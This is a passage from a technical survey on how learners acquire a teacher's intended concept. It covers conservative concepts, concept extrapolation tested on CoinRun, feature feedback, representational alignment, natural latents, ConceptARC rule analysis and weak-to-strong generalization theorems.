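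*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) offers a practical method for neural networks. It trains one network with several outputs, called heads. All the heads must fit the labelled examples, but training penalises them for giving similar answers on unlabelled cases from the new setting. The teacher then labels the cases on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that gets the most of these right. The heads are a small sample of the version space, so the teacher can choose only among the concepts that training happened to produce.

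Language models can ask questions in words, but they first have to recognise that they need to ask. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best models misjudged their own competence more than one time in five, and proposes a form of reinforcement learning to improve this judgement.

### Conservative concepts

When asking is impractical, a learner could leave doubtful cases out of the concept. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes a teacher who says yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no to 4, 14 and 28. The simplest rule is "odd numbers", which also accepts −1 and odd numbers with a billion digits. A *conservative concept* is a rule that is still fairly simple but accepts as few cases as possible, such as "odd numbers between 3 and 19". The narrowest rule accepts only the four numbers the teacher approved, so it is useless for finding new ones.

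The proposal is meant for machines that have to produce something. Suppose a machine sees five burritos and five other objects, and then has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. If none of the objects was poisoned, the simplest rule that fits them need not exclude poison. Adding a burrito laced with botulinum toxin as a negative example may not teach the machine to avoid ricin. A conservative rule would keep the machine's burrito similar to the five good ones, so the teacher wouldn't need to think of every poison. The rule has to describe the burritos themselves, not pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one.

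Taylor and colleagues suggest accepting only cases that are unambiguously positive, which here means cases that every rule in the version space accepts. This caution works only as well as the learner's hypothesis class allows. After the four examples, a single-interval learner would accept everything from 3 to 8, but a two-interval learner would accept only 3 and 8. The threshold learner, after "2 no" and "3 yes", would accept everything from 3 to 12.

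A further objection, from Arbital, is that a powerful machine searches for the member of the concept that scores best on some other measure, such as cost, rather than picking a typical one. Even a narrow concept may contain a few dangerous cases, and such a search could find them. One suggested remedy is to have the machine flag any unusual step in its plan and ask a person to check it.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) doubted that designers need to build in conservatism. He argued that if they have a reliable process for judging burritos and reward the machine according to its verdicts, a machine that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" will stick to it to earn the reward. Without such a process, he saw no hope that the machine would generalise as intended. Yudkowsky replied that generalising cautiously from samples seemed much easier than building a judge that could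 detect every poison. Christiano thought the key question was how powerful the judge must be. If it has to examine only 1% of the burritos, it can use 50 times the resources of the machine that makes them, which he thought would probably be enough. But he also called finding a strategy that lets the judge win the biggest open problem for his approach.

### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, wants the learner to extend its concept safely from a narrow training situation to a more general one, instead of staying close to the situations it has already seen. His collection *concept extrapolation key posts* calls this *concept extrapolation*. It is needed when features that used to occur together no longer do, which he calls *model splintering*.

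Armstrong describes the mechanism in the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). Suppose a system is rewarded for pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them, and not for pictures of unsmiling people with "sad" written on them. If it is later shown pictures of unsmiling people with "happy" written on them, it should produce two candidates for what the reward was based on, the facial expression and the word, and leave the choice open.

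Unlabelled cases help the learner decide which ambiguities to raise. In another of his examples, each picture shows two handwritten digits, one above the other, and both are 0 or both are 1. People see two features, but every curve of every digit would also separate the two groups. If new pictures show a 0 above a 1, the useful question is whether the label depends on the top digit or the bottom one. This partly answers Soares's worry about endless questions, because the learner can ignore differences between features that always agree in the unlabelled cases. But it can't warn the teacher about features that first disagree after it has started to act.

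*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on a video game designed to reveal when an agent has learned the wrong goal. The agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. The researchers then put the coin in random places and gave no further reward.

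Their system recorded scenes from 50 of the new levels and compared them with rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training. It then produced two candidate reward functions (numerical scores for what the agent is trying to achieve), one matching "go right" and the other "get the coin". A person looked at a typical image for each and chose the coin. The agent then trained on the new levels using that reward function.

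| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Maximises the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| Uses the candidate a person chose | 71.7% |

The agent also turned back for coins that the ordinary agent left behind, which is better evidence that it learned the right goal than the percentages alone. It still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and without results for an agent trained directly on randomly placed coins, we can't tell how many of those failures were due to poor play. The algorithm is proprietary, and the test used a single game with two obvious candidate goals.

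A teacher who knows which features might not always occur together has a simpler remedy, which is to vary them separately in the training examples. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which introduced this test, found that agents ignored the coin less often when its position varied more during training. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in a level. Concept extrapolation is meant for features that nobody thought to vary.

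Asking works only if the intended concept is among the few candidates the system presents. Armstrong believes it often will be. For a system trained on videos of happy people, the concept "videos of happy people" may fit the data best, but "happy people" should come soon after it among the candidates if the system understands the world well. He admits that he has not proved this, and that no theory implies that extrapolation must succeed or must fail. Soares is more pessimistic about alignment methods in general. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, he expects that when a system becomes generally capable, its abilities will carry over to new situations but its alignment will not. Armstrong's answer is to update the system's goals whenever its model of the world changes, but a test in a video game can't show whether this would work for a generally capable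 system.

### Naming the feature that matters

In all these methods, the teacher replies with a label or a choice between candidates. She could also explain why the learner is wrong. In *discriminative feature feedback*, the learner justifies each answer by pointing to an earlier case with the same label. For instance, it calls an animal a zebra because the animal resembles a zebra it has already seen. If the answer is right, the teacher adds nothing. If it is wrong, she gives the correct label, "horse", and names a feature that separates the two cases, such as the new animal's lack of stripes.

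Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, work out how many mistakes such a learner must make. They replace the hypothesis class with a *teacher class*, in which each possible teacher has a labelling rule and a way of choosing features. The class's *DFF dimension* is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force by picking the cases and the replies, which must always agree with at least one teacher in the class. They prove that the best deterministic learner never makes more mistakes than this. If the cases form R groups, each defined by at most M features, the dimension is at most RM, so with five groups of four features each, this learner would make at most 20 mistakes.

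In their most striking example, each case has infinitely many yes-or-no features, and the intended concept is one of those features. With labels alone, an opponent who chooses the cases can make the learner wrong every time, forever, because each choice can leave infinitely many features that might be the concept. With explanations, the learner makes at most one mistake. It answers no each time and points to a case where every feature is no. The first time it is wrong, the only feature the teacher can name is the concept itself. The gain is smaller when the number of features is finite. With a million features, a learner that follows the majority of its remaining rules makes at most 19 mistakes from labels alone.

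Explanations can make the learner more vulnerable to a teacher who sometimes errs. If the dimension is d and the teacher departs from her rule at most k times, restarting the learner after every d + 1 mistakes limits the total to (k + 1)d + k. With d and k both 10, that is 120 mistakes, and for some teacher classes no learner can guarantee fewer than 98. A comparable problem with labels alone would lead to about 30 mistakes, ignoring constants. In the worst case, the learner gains no information from the features a teacher names until it has collected d of them for the same earlier case, and if she mislabelled that case, all d are worthless. For other classes, the teacher's errors do much less harm, and Bar Oz and colleagues leave open which properties of a class make the difference.

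The guarantee still requires the teacher to belong to the class the learner assumes. The teacher and learner must also share a set of features. If the learner has no feature for stripes, it learns no more from being told that the horse has no stripes than it did from the label.

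## Comparing and aligning the representations of people and machines

Even when a teacher and a learner describe cases by the same features, they may disagree about which cases are alike. This matters because many learners generalise by similarity.

### The same rule with different ideas of nearness

A *nearest-neighbour learner* gives each new case the label of the most similar example it has seen. Suppose the cases are again the numbers 1 to 12, and the teacher means "1 to 4". She gives two examples, 4 labelled yes and 5 labelled no. A learner that measures nearness by subtraction answers yes to 1, 2, 3 and 4, as she intended. A learner that treats the numbers as hours on a clock also answers yes to 11 and 12, because on a clock face they are closer to 4 than to 5.

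Both learners copy the label of the nearest example, but they have different hypothesis classes when given one yes example and one no example. The first can learn any rule with a single cut, such as "up to 4" or "from 9". The second, the clock learner, always answers yes to six hours in a row, unless some hours are equally near to both examples. Only "1 to 6" and "7 to 12" belong to both classes. The clock learner needs at least three examples to learn "1 to 4", such as 2 yes, 7 no and 11 no. Either learner can reproduce any pattern once the teacher has labelled all twelve numbers, so the difference in representation matters most when there are few examples.

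### Measuring representational alignment

*Representational alignment* is the degree to which two learners judge the same cases to be similar. Researchers compare these similarity judgments because they usually can't compare features directly. One neural network may represent an image with 768 numbers and another with 1,152, and nobody can list the features a person uses.

One standard method is *representational similarity analysis*, which Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) describe in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. The researcher works out how similar each learner finds every pair of items, then calculates the rank correlation between the two lists of similarities. The result is 1 if both learners rank the pairs in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. For the subtraction learner and the clock learner, the correlation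 across the 66 pairs of numbers is 0.68.

People find it easier to say which of three items is the odd one out. Given 1, 4 and 12, the subtraction learner would pick 12 and the clock learner would pick 4. The alignment score is the share of such triplets on which two learners agree. Random guessing would give a score of one third.

A third method compares each item's k nearest neighbours in the two learners' representations and counts how many they have in common. With k = 2, the two number learners share 92% of their neighbours, because their neighbours differ only at the ends of the range. Their alignment is therefore nearly perfect by this local measure but mediocre by one that includes long distances.

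### Teaching across a mismatch

*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a mismatch between the teacher's and student's representations harms learning. In its set-up, called GRADE, the teacher and the student each have a grid of the same items, and items that are closer together are more similar. The researchers create a mismatch by swapping pairs of items, and they compute alignment from the distances between the swapped items. Every item belongs to a class, such as one of the grid's quadrants. The teacher finds the centre of each class on its own grid and reveals the label of one item per class. The student then labels the remaining items.

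In the simulations, the student was a nearest-neighbour learner, and some teachers were wrong about some of the labels. Among teachers with the same error rate, students learned more from the better-aligned ones, unless that rate was very high. A well-aligned teacher that made many mistakes could get better results than a poorly aligned one that made none.

The researchers then taught 480 people, 20 in each of 24 conditions. Half saw a blank grid of 36 cells, and half saw 49 stick-figure dinosaurs whose features varied across the grid. People whose teacher made no errors but had an alignment of 0.3 did about as well as people whose teacher had an alignment of 0.8 but got 40% of the labels wrong.

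That comparison is partly simulated, because no teacher in the human experiment made errors. The researchers simulated errors by changing some of the correct answers afterwards and re-marking the same responses. In a real lesson, one mislabelled example could mislead a student about a whole quadrant, so the simulation may overstate how well the error-prone teacher would have done.

People also didn't behave as the nearest-neighbour model predicts when each class filled one column of the grid. A nearest-neighbour learner with one example from the middle of each column would get nearly every cell right. Many participants filled the grid with other patterns, such as tilings, and Sucholutsky and colleagues suspect that people don't expect classes to come in columns. On the blank grids, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was 0.59 across the six levels of alignment, which is weak evidence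 with so few points. On the dinosaur grids it was 0.86. A teacher who knows how a student judges similarity may still need to know which patterns the student expects.

A teacher with several students has to compromise between their representations. In another simulation, the teacher tested 100 sets of examples on a model of its class and used the set with the best average result. Accuracy was high with one student, fell rapidly as the class grew, and then levelled off. Larger classes were also more varied, so the simulation doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of diversity.

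The researchers also used alignment and error rates to match simulated students with teachers, with modest benefits. When students and teachers came in similar clusters, average accuracy was 38% with this method, 37% when every student went to the most accurate teacher, and 43% under the best possible assignment. When students and teachers varied independently, matching and sending everyone to the most accurate teacher both gave 39%, although the best tenth of students reached 61% with matching and 57% without it.

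### Training machines on human similarity judgments

If a machine and its teacher differ in which things they treat as similar, one remedy is to change the machine's representation. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this with vision models, neural networks that turn each image into a list of numbers. They argue that such models represent two breeds of dog as similar but often fail to capture broader relationships, such as that dogs and fish are both animals. One model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

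The researchers started from 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people had made about pictures of 1,854 objects. They used these in three steps.

1. They took a strong image model and learned a linear adjustment to its representation that brought its choices closer to people's. The adjustment also took account of how uncertain people were about each triplet. Agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%, close to the ceiling of 67% that disagreement among people imposes.
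2. They had the adjusted model judge ten million triplets of other photographs. Each triplet contained two images from one cluster of similar pictures and one from a different cluster.
3. They trained other vision models to reproduce these judgments, with a penalty for moving too far from their original settings.

To test the result, they collected new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people at three levels of difference. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

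| Triplets | Models before | Models after | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine differences within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundaries between classes | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

A model can score higher than a typical person because the test compares its answers with the majority answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had not had this training, scored about the same as the better vision models before retraining, or slightly higher, but clearly lower than the retrained models.

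The training also helped with new classification tasks. Given only one labelled example per class, the retrained models were more accurate in 32 of 40 comparisons, and one model's accuracy at classifying pet breeds rose to 2.7 times its earlier level. All the models improved when the test images came from different subgroups of a class than the training images. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models often misclassify and people don't, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These results are stronger evidence than the similarity scores are that a more human-like representation leads a learner to the intended rule.

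The method teaches models a single, averaged sense of similarity. A person might group a wolf with a dog when sorting by ancestry and with a cliff edge when sorting by danger, but the trained models do not adjust for context. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that people and cultures may differ systematically in their judgments, and that models trained to match human judgments can also reproduce human mistakes.

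### Whether learners converge without help

Such training would be unnecessary if capable learners arrived at the same concepts by themselves. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that, under certain conditions, one learner's concept can be recovered from another's.

Their proof concerns *latent variables*, quantities that a model uses to explain observations without observing them directly. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Their models make the same predictions about both parts but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it satisfies two conditions:

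1. **Mediation.** Given Λ, the two parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
2. **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately satisfies two conditions. Anyone can work it out from a sample taken at either end of the container. Once they know it, the exact state of the molecules at one end gives them almost no further information about the molecules at the other.

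The theorem states that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. Both ends of the container carry information about its temperature. If Bob's latent left the temperature out, the two ends would still be informative about each other given his latent, which would violate mediation.

No other kind of latent has this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each part separately, which is the redundancy condition.

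The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records whether each batch had a majority of heads. The two answers almost always match, so knowing one leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the other, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer.

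The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, so it doesn't cover a disagreement like the one between "green" and "grue". It also assumes that they agree on how to divide the world into parts. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a natural latent may not exist even when both assumptions hold, and they don't show that the concepts people want to teach are natural latents.

A learner may also be able to work out a concept from its representation without generalising according to that concept. If Bob's latent is the complete state of the molecules at one end, he could calculate the temperature from it. But a nearest-neighbour learner that compared complete states might not treat two gases at the same temperature as similar.

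A different case for convergence comes from experiments. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the idea by treating images, text and brain activity as projections of one underlying reality. Researchers test the hypothesis by giving photographs to an image model and the matching captions to a language model, then checking whether both models represent the same items as similar. The raw scores for this agreement rise with the capability of the language model.

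Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons why the scores might rise without convergence. More capable models tend to be larger, and some measures give higher scores to wider representations even when they are unrelated. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so having more layers makes a high score by chance more likely.

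To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which photograph and recalculated the best match. They counted only similarity above a threshold that the shuffled data rarely reached. Across 204 pairs of models and 1,024 photographs with text, this correction lowered the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities. For shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. With more capable models, the representations became more similar in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

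Later work disputes how to interpret this result. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that the correction for choosing the best layer can itself remove the trend in CKA, which leaves global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they are local or global. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more broadly that correlated activity in two models doesn't prove that they represent the same thing.

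Some of the similarity may have nothing to do with learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models with random weights had a CKA score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models, so models with the same architecture can evidently be alike before they see any data. The trained models' representations were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, and the similarity didn't extend to the later processing that produces an answer.

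Shared neighbours help a teacher most when every new case has a labelled example nearby. The subtraction learner and the clock learner share 92% of their neighbours, yet after two examples, 4 and 5, they disagreed about 11 and 12, which are far from both. The vision models had a similar weakness before retraining, since most matched people much better on the boundaries between classes than on broad categories.

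### Whether shared concepts must come before shared values

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can share values. Suppose an adult and a young child want to divide some juice equally. The child has not yet learned that pouring juice into a taller, thinner glass doesn't change the amount, and so thinks the taller glass holds more. The two may disagree about which division is fair, even though both want equal shares.

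A common language doesn't prove that two speakers share concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "a stage in a rabbit's life" or "an undetached part of a rabbit", and each meaning fits everything the linguist could observe. Rane and colleagues describe an image classifier that labeled pictures "wolf" when they had snow in the background. They propose that AI systems should share concepts with people at least as well as people share them with one another. For this, they recommend connecting words to input from several senses and correcting misunderstandings through conversation.

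One objection is that people cooperate without fully sharing concepts. Rane and colleagues accept that people often mean different things by "love" or "democracy", but say that a common language at least lets them discuss the difference. Sometimes even discussion is unnecessary, because agreement on the cases that arise can be enough. If the adult poured the juice into two identical glasses, the child would agree that the shares were equal.

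A machine also may not need to think with human concepts. The adult can predict the child's complaint without sharing the child's idea of quantity. Similarly, a machine could use its own concepts for most purposes and keep an accurate model of what people mean by theirs. Rane and colleagues themselves mention a case where thinking differently helped, when the program AlphaGo defeated a champion at the board game Go with a move that he said no human would have made. They want human-like concepts mainly for machines that operate among people, such as self-driving cars.

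Settling concepts before values is hardest when the concepts already contain values. Two people who agree on every fact about a punishment may still disagree about whether it is cruel, so they can't settle what "cruel" covers before discussing their values. The argument works better for concepts like "pedestrian" or "amount of juice", where a machine could get the facts wrong while trying to do what people want. In 2023, some of the same researchers tested a version of the claim with a learner that infers goals from behaviour.

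### Right answers from unintended rules

If a learner can state its rule in words, a teacher can compare it with the one she intended. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute did this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid. People saw the grids as pictures, while the models received a number from 0 to 9 for the colour of each cell.

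Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three AI models for their rules as well as their answers. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the least frequent numbers in the grid and, if there were several, choose the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer, but it depended on the arbitrary numbers used to code the colours, so it could have failed if they had been numbered differently.

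| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

The gap between people and models is uncertain, because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. People might also have used some of the same shortcuts if they had seen numbers instead of pictures. A model may not have followed the rule it stated, although the rule and the answer matched in over 90% of the cases Beger and colleagues checked.

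When the models received pictures, by contrast, a teacher who looked only at their answers would have underestimated what they had learned. The o3 model stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced only 29.2% of the grids correctly. It often understood the change but failed to carry it out.

All three models date from 2025, but a small test suggests that a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, also depends on how colours are coded. Beger and colleagues gave it two related sets of puzzles, first with the usual numbers for colours and then with symbols such as "?" and "&". The puzzles were otherwise identical, but accuracy was substantially lower with the symbols.

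Testing a learner on more cases can also expose an unintended rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best of the openly available models they tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

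If the model had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of puzzles. It therefore seems to have found a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partial one for many others. Some failures may also be mistakes in applying the right rule, like GPT-5-nano's deductive errors. Faulty puzzles are unlikely to explain most failures, since the researchers checked every puzzle by hand and at least one model solved all ten grids in 69% of the puzzles.

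Mondorf and colleagues also examined how Qwen3.5-27B represented the puzzles internally. They measured how often two puzzles with the same label had closer representations than two with different labels, which would happen half of the time by chance. In the layer where the grouping was clearest, the figure was 73% for puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object. It was 64.5% for puzzles built on the same human concept. The model's representations thus group puzzles more by operation than by the designers' intended concepts. The researchers haven't shown that the model uses this grouping to produce its answers.

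More examples greatly reduced the problem for a much smaller model trained from scratch. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of puzzles when given three examples per puzzle, and in 58% when given 24. The second figure is more than twice the rate of Qwen3.5-27B with three examples.

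## When the labels miss part of what the teacher means

A teacher's labels may not match the concept she has in mind. She may overlook something she cares about, or leave the labelling to a weaker system. A learner trained on such labels can be worse than, as good as, or better than its teacher, depending on which of her errors its hypothesis class can reproduce.

### Three rules and three errors

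The labels follow a rule g, which may differ from both the intended concept h\* and the learned rule h. The *teacher error* is the rate at which g differs from h\*. The *imitation error* is the rate at which h differs from g, and the *true error* is, as before, the rate at which h differs from h\*. Someone who has only the labels can measure only the imitation error.

Suppose the teacher again means "3 to 8", but she may mislabel a number. Each learner sees all twelve labels and picks the rule that contradicts the fewest of them. The table shows the number of errors out of 12.

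| Labels | Rules the learner can consider | Teacher error | Imitation error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 wrongly labelled no | One interval | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 wrongly labelled no | Up to two intervals | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 wrongly labelled yes | One interval | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All correct | "x is at least t" | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A single interval can't include 3 and 8 but leave out 5, so the single-interval learner includes 5 despite the teacher's wrong label and is more accurate than its teacher. If we replace it with the two-interval learner, the imitation error falls from 1 to 0, but the true error rises from 0 to 1. A learner can therefore match the labels better while matching the intended concept less well. The single-interval learner can still reproduce the wrong label on 9, because "3 to 9" is also an interval.

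For yes-or-no rules, the three errors are related by a simple formula. The learner is wrong when it copies a wrong label or departs from a correct one, so

true error = teacher error + imitation error − 2c,

where c is the share of cases on which the learner departs from a wrong label. If the labels are wrong on 10% of cases and the learner departs from them on 3%, its true error is 7% if every departure is a correction and 13% if none is.

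### A factor the teacher cannot represent

If a valuer prices houses by size and location but never considers damp, a learner trained on her valuations has no reason to consider damp either, even if its data include moisture readings. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (Hara and Hino, 2026) analyses this situation mathematically for *distillation*, in which a small neural network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one.

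The model has separate networks for the true rule, the teacher and the learner. Their outputs are numbers, so each error is half the mean squared difference between two outputs. The true rule combines the responses of several hidden units. Each unit responds to one of two shared factors, to a component of its own, and to a further factor, U₃, which affects every unit. The teacher has the same structure but lacks U₃. A number δ sets the strength of U₃ in the true rule. After each example, the learner adjusts its weights to bring its output closer to the teacher's.

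Hara and Hino prove two results:

1. The course of learning and the imitation error don't depend on δ at all. Each adjustment depends only on the difference between the teacher's output and the learner's, and δ affects neither.
2. The true error rises steadily with δ, at a rate roughly proportional to the number of units in the true rule. Because every unit shares the missing factor, the omissions add up instead of averaging out.

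The first result is true almost by construction, since the learner never sees the true rule. The second shows how much of the true error the imitation error can miss. With δ at 0.15, U₃ supplies only 13% of the variance in each unit's input, but when the true rule had 12 units, the true error exceeded the imitation error by about 0.27. The larger learners' imitation error was itself only about 0.09. Someone monitoring only the imitation error would have seen exactly the same progress with δ at zero.

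Giving the learner more units barely reduced the difference. The learner can represent U₃, which is just one direction in the input, but using that direction doesn't help it fit the labels.

As a diagnostic, Hara and Hino propose the *gap*, which is the true error minus the imitation error. If t₀, t and s are the outputs of the true rule, the teacher and the learner, and E denotes an average over inputs, then

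gap = teacher error + E[(t₀ − t)(t − s)].

When imitation is perfect, t equals s and the gap equals the teacher error. If the imitation error is small but the gap is large, this therefore suggests that the teacher error is large, and a bigger learner may not help. If the imitation error is large and the gap is small, the learner may be too limited, as with the threshold learner in the table.

Computing the gap requires correct answers for at least a sample of cases. Hara and Hino acknowledge that these are often unavailable, and suggest substitutes such as other teachers or separate evaluations of the teacher. A gap of zero also doesn't prove that the teacher is right. In their model, the gap is zero when δ is zero, even though the teacher's units and the true rule's still have different private components. Under a simplifying assumption, the learner picks up none of those components, so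 it ends up equally far from the teacher and the true rule.

### How a learner can outperform its teacher

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from GPT-2, a much weaker model. On various tasks, GPT-4 became more accurate than the labels it learned from, though not as accurate as it would have been with correct ones. The researchers called this *weak-to-strong generalization*. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved a theorem that explains how it can happen.

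The theorem is about rules that output numbers, and it measures errors by the mean squared difference. It calls the imitation error the *misfit* and makes three assumptions. The learner's class contains the target. The class is *convex*, which means that any weighted average of two rules in it is also in it. And the learner finds the rule in its class that is closest to the labels. Then

true error ≤ teacher error − misfit.

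If the teacher error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.03, the learner's true error is at most 0.07. The convexity assumption holds for a neural network if training adjusts only its last linear layer, which is a common way to adapt a large model to a new task.

A case with two equally likely inputs shows where the improvement comes from. The correct answer to both is 2, but the teacher's labels are 5 and 1. The learner has to give both inputs the same number, so it chooses the average, 3. The teacher error is (3² + 1²)/2 = 5, the misfit is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4, and the learner's true error is 1. Averaging removes the part of the teacher's error that differs between the two labels, leaving only the part they share.

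The proof treats each rule as a point and the mean squared difference between two rules as the squared distance between their points. Let W be the teacher's labels, T the target, and S the learner's rule. S is the *projection* of W onto the learner's class, meaning the point in the class closest to W.

1. The class is convex and contains both S and T, so it contains the whole straight line between them.
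2. Moving a fraction t of the way from S to T changes the squared distance to W by −2t · E[(W − S)(T − S)] + t² · E[(T − S)²]. For small t, the first term dominates. If E[(W − S)(T − S)] were positive, a small step would bring the learner closer to W, but S is already the closest point. The expectation is therefore zero or negative, which means that the angle at S between W and T is at least 90 degrees.
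3. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the opposite side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two. The teacher error is therefore at least the misfit plus the true error.

Without the assumptions, a teacher error of 0.10 and a misfit of 0.03 would only narrow the true error to between about 0.02 and 0.24. The assumption that the class contains the target is especially important. Suppose the labels 5 and 1 are correct. The learner still answers 3 and the misfit is still 4, but the teacher error is now 0 and the learner's true error is 4, so the misfit is now the amount by which the learner is worse than the teacher, rather than better.

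Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for a class whose best rule has a small error ε (the approximation error). This version adds terms proportional to √ε, which can be large even when ε is small. When ε is 0.01, the limit in the example rises from 0.07 to above 0.15, so the result no longer guarantees any improvement on the teacher.

### Beyond squared error and convex classes

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to the many systems that predict probabilities for categories rather than numerical values. Squared error is one of a family of measures called Bregman divergences, and the triangle argument works for all of them. They include the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which differs from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, only by an amount that the learner can't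 affect. But KL divergence isn't symmetric, and the theorem requires the learner to minimise it in the opposite direction from ordinary training.

Classes of probability rules usually aren't convex. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by letting the learner average k of its rules, which adds an error proportional to √(c/k) for c categories. Ignoring constants, averaging 100 rules adds an error of about 0.14 with two categories and 3.2 with a thousand. The theorem limits the loss, so it doesn't guarantee that the learner gives more correct answers than its teacher.

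*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) averages over the randomness in training, without assuming that the class is convex or that it contains the target. Many teachers could have produced the same learner. If the learner's predictions equal a suitable average of those teachers' predictions, its expected gain equals its expected misfit. Otherwise the guarantee includes a correction term, for which the paper gives a formula.

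In one of their examples, a very large learner has half as many training examples as input features. The correction term vanishes and the misfit approaches half the variance of the teacher's weights, so the learner is reliably better than its teacher on average. But averaging removes only errors that vary from one teacher to the next, so if every possible valuer ignores damp, their average will ignore it too.

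### How closely the gain matches the misfit

In Charikar and colleagues' tests on 100 artificial tasks, the learner's gain over its teacher was almost exactly equal to the misfit. When they swapped the two networks, so that the better one taught, the misfit instead matched how much worse the learner did than its teacher. The same reversal occurred when both networks had little data to learn their representations from. The larger network then had the worse representation and became less accurate than the smaller one that taught it. In this theory, a "strong" learner is one whose representation suits the task, which need not be the larger model.

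The theorem fitted real data less well. Charikar and colleagues used eight small networks to teach a large one to predict properties of molecules, on each of three datasets. In all 24 combinations, the average true error was above the theorem's limit, which is the teacher error minus the misfit. On one dataset the limit was as low as −0.89, although a squared error cannot be negative, and the actual error was 1.39. The limit was still useful for ranking, since the learner with the lowest limit was the most accurate of the eight on two of the three datasets. However, calculating the limit requires the teacher error, and therefore some correct labels.

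Mulgund and Pabbaraju found a similar pattern when GPT-2 taught three larger versions of itself on four text datasets. Every learner had a lower loss than its teacher, and learners with a larger misfit did better, but the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit. They attribute this mainly to the target being outside the learners' classes, because even learners trained on correct labels had a noticeable loss. When they used the best such learner's predictions as the standard of correctness, the gain and the misfit matched more closely. That supports their explanation, but a teacher wants the learner to agree with the intended concept rather than with the best rule available to the learner.

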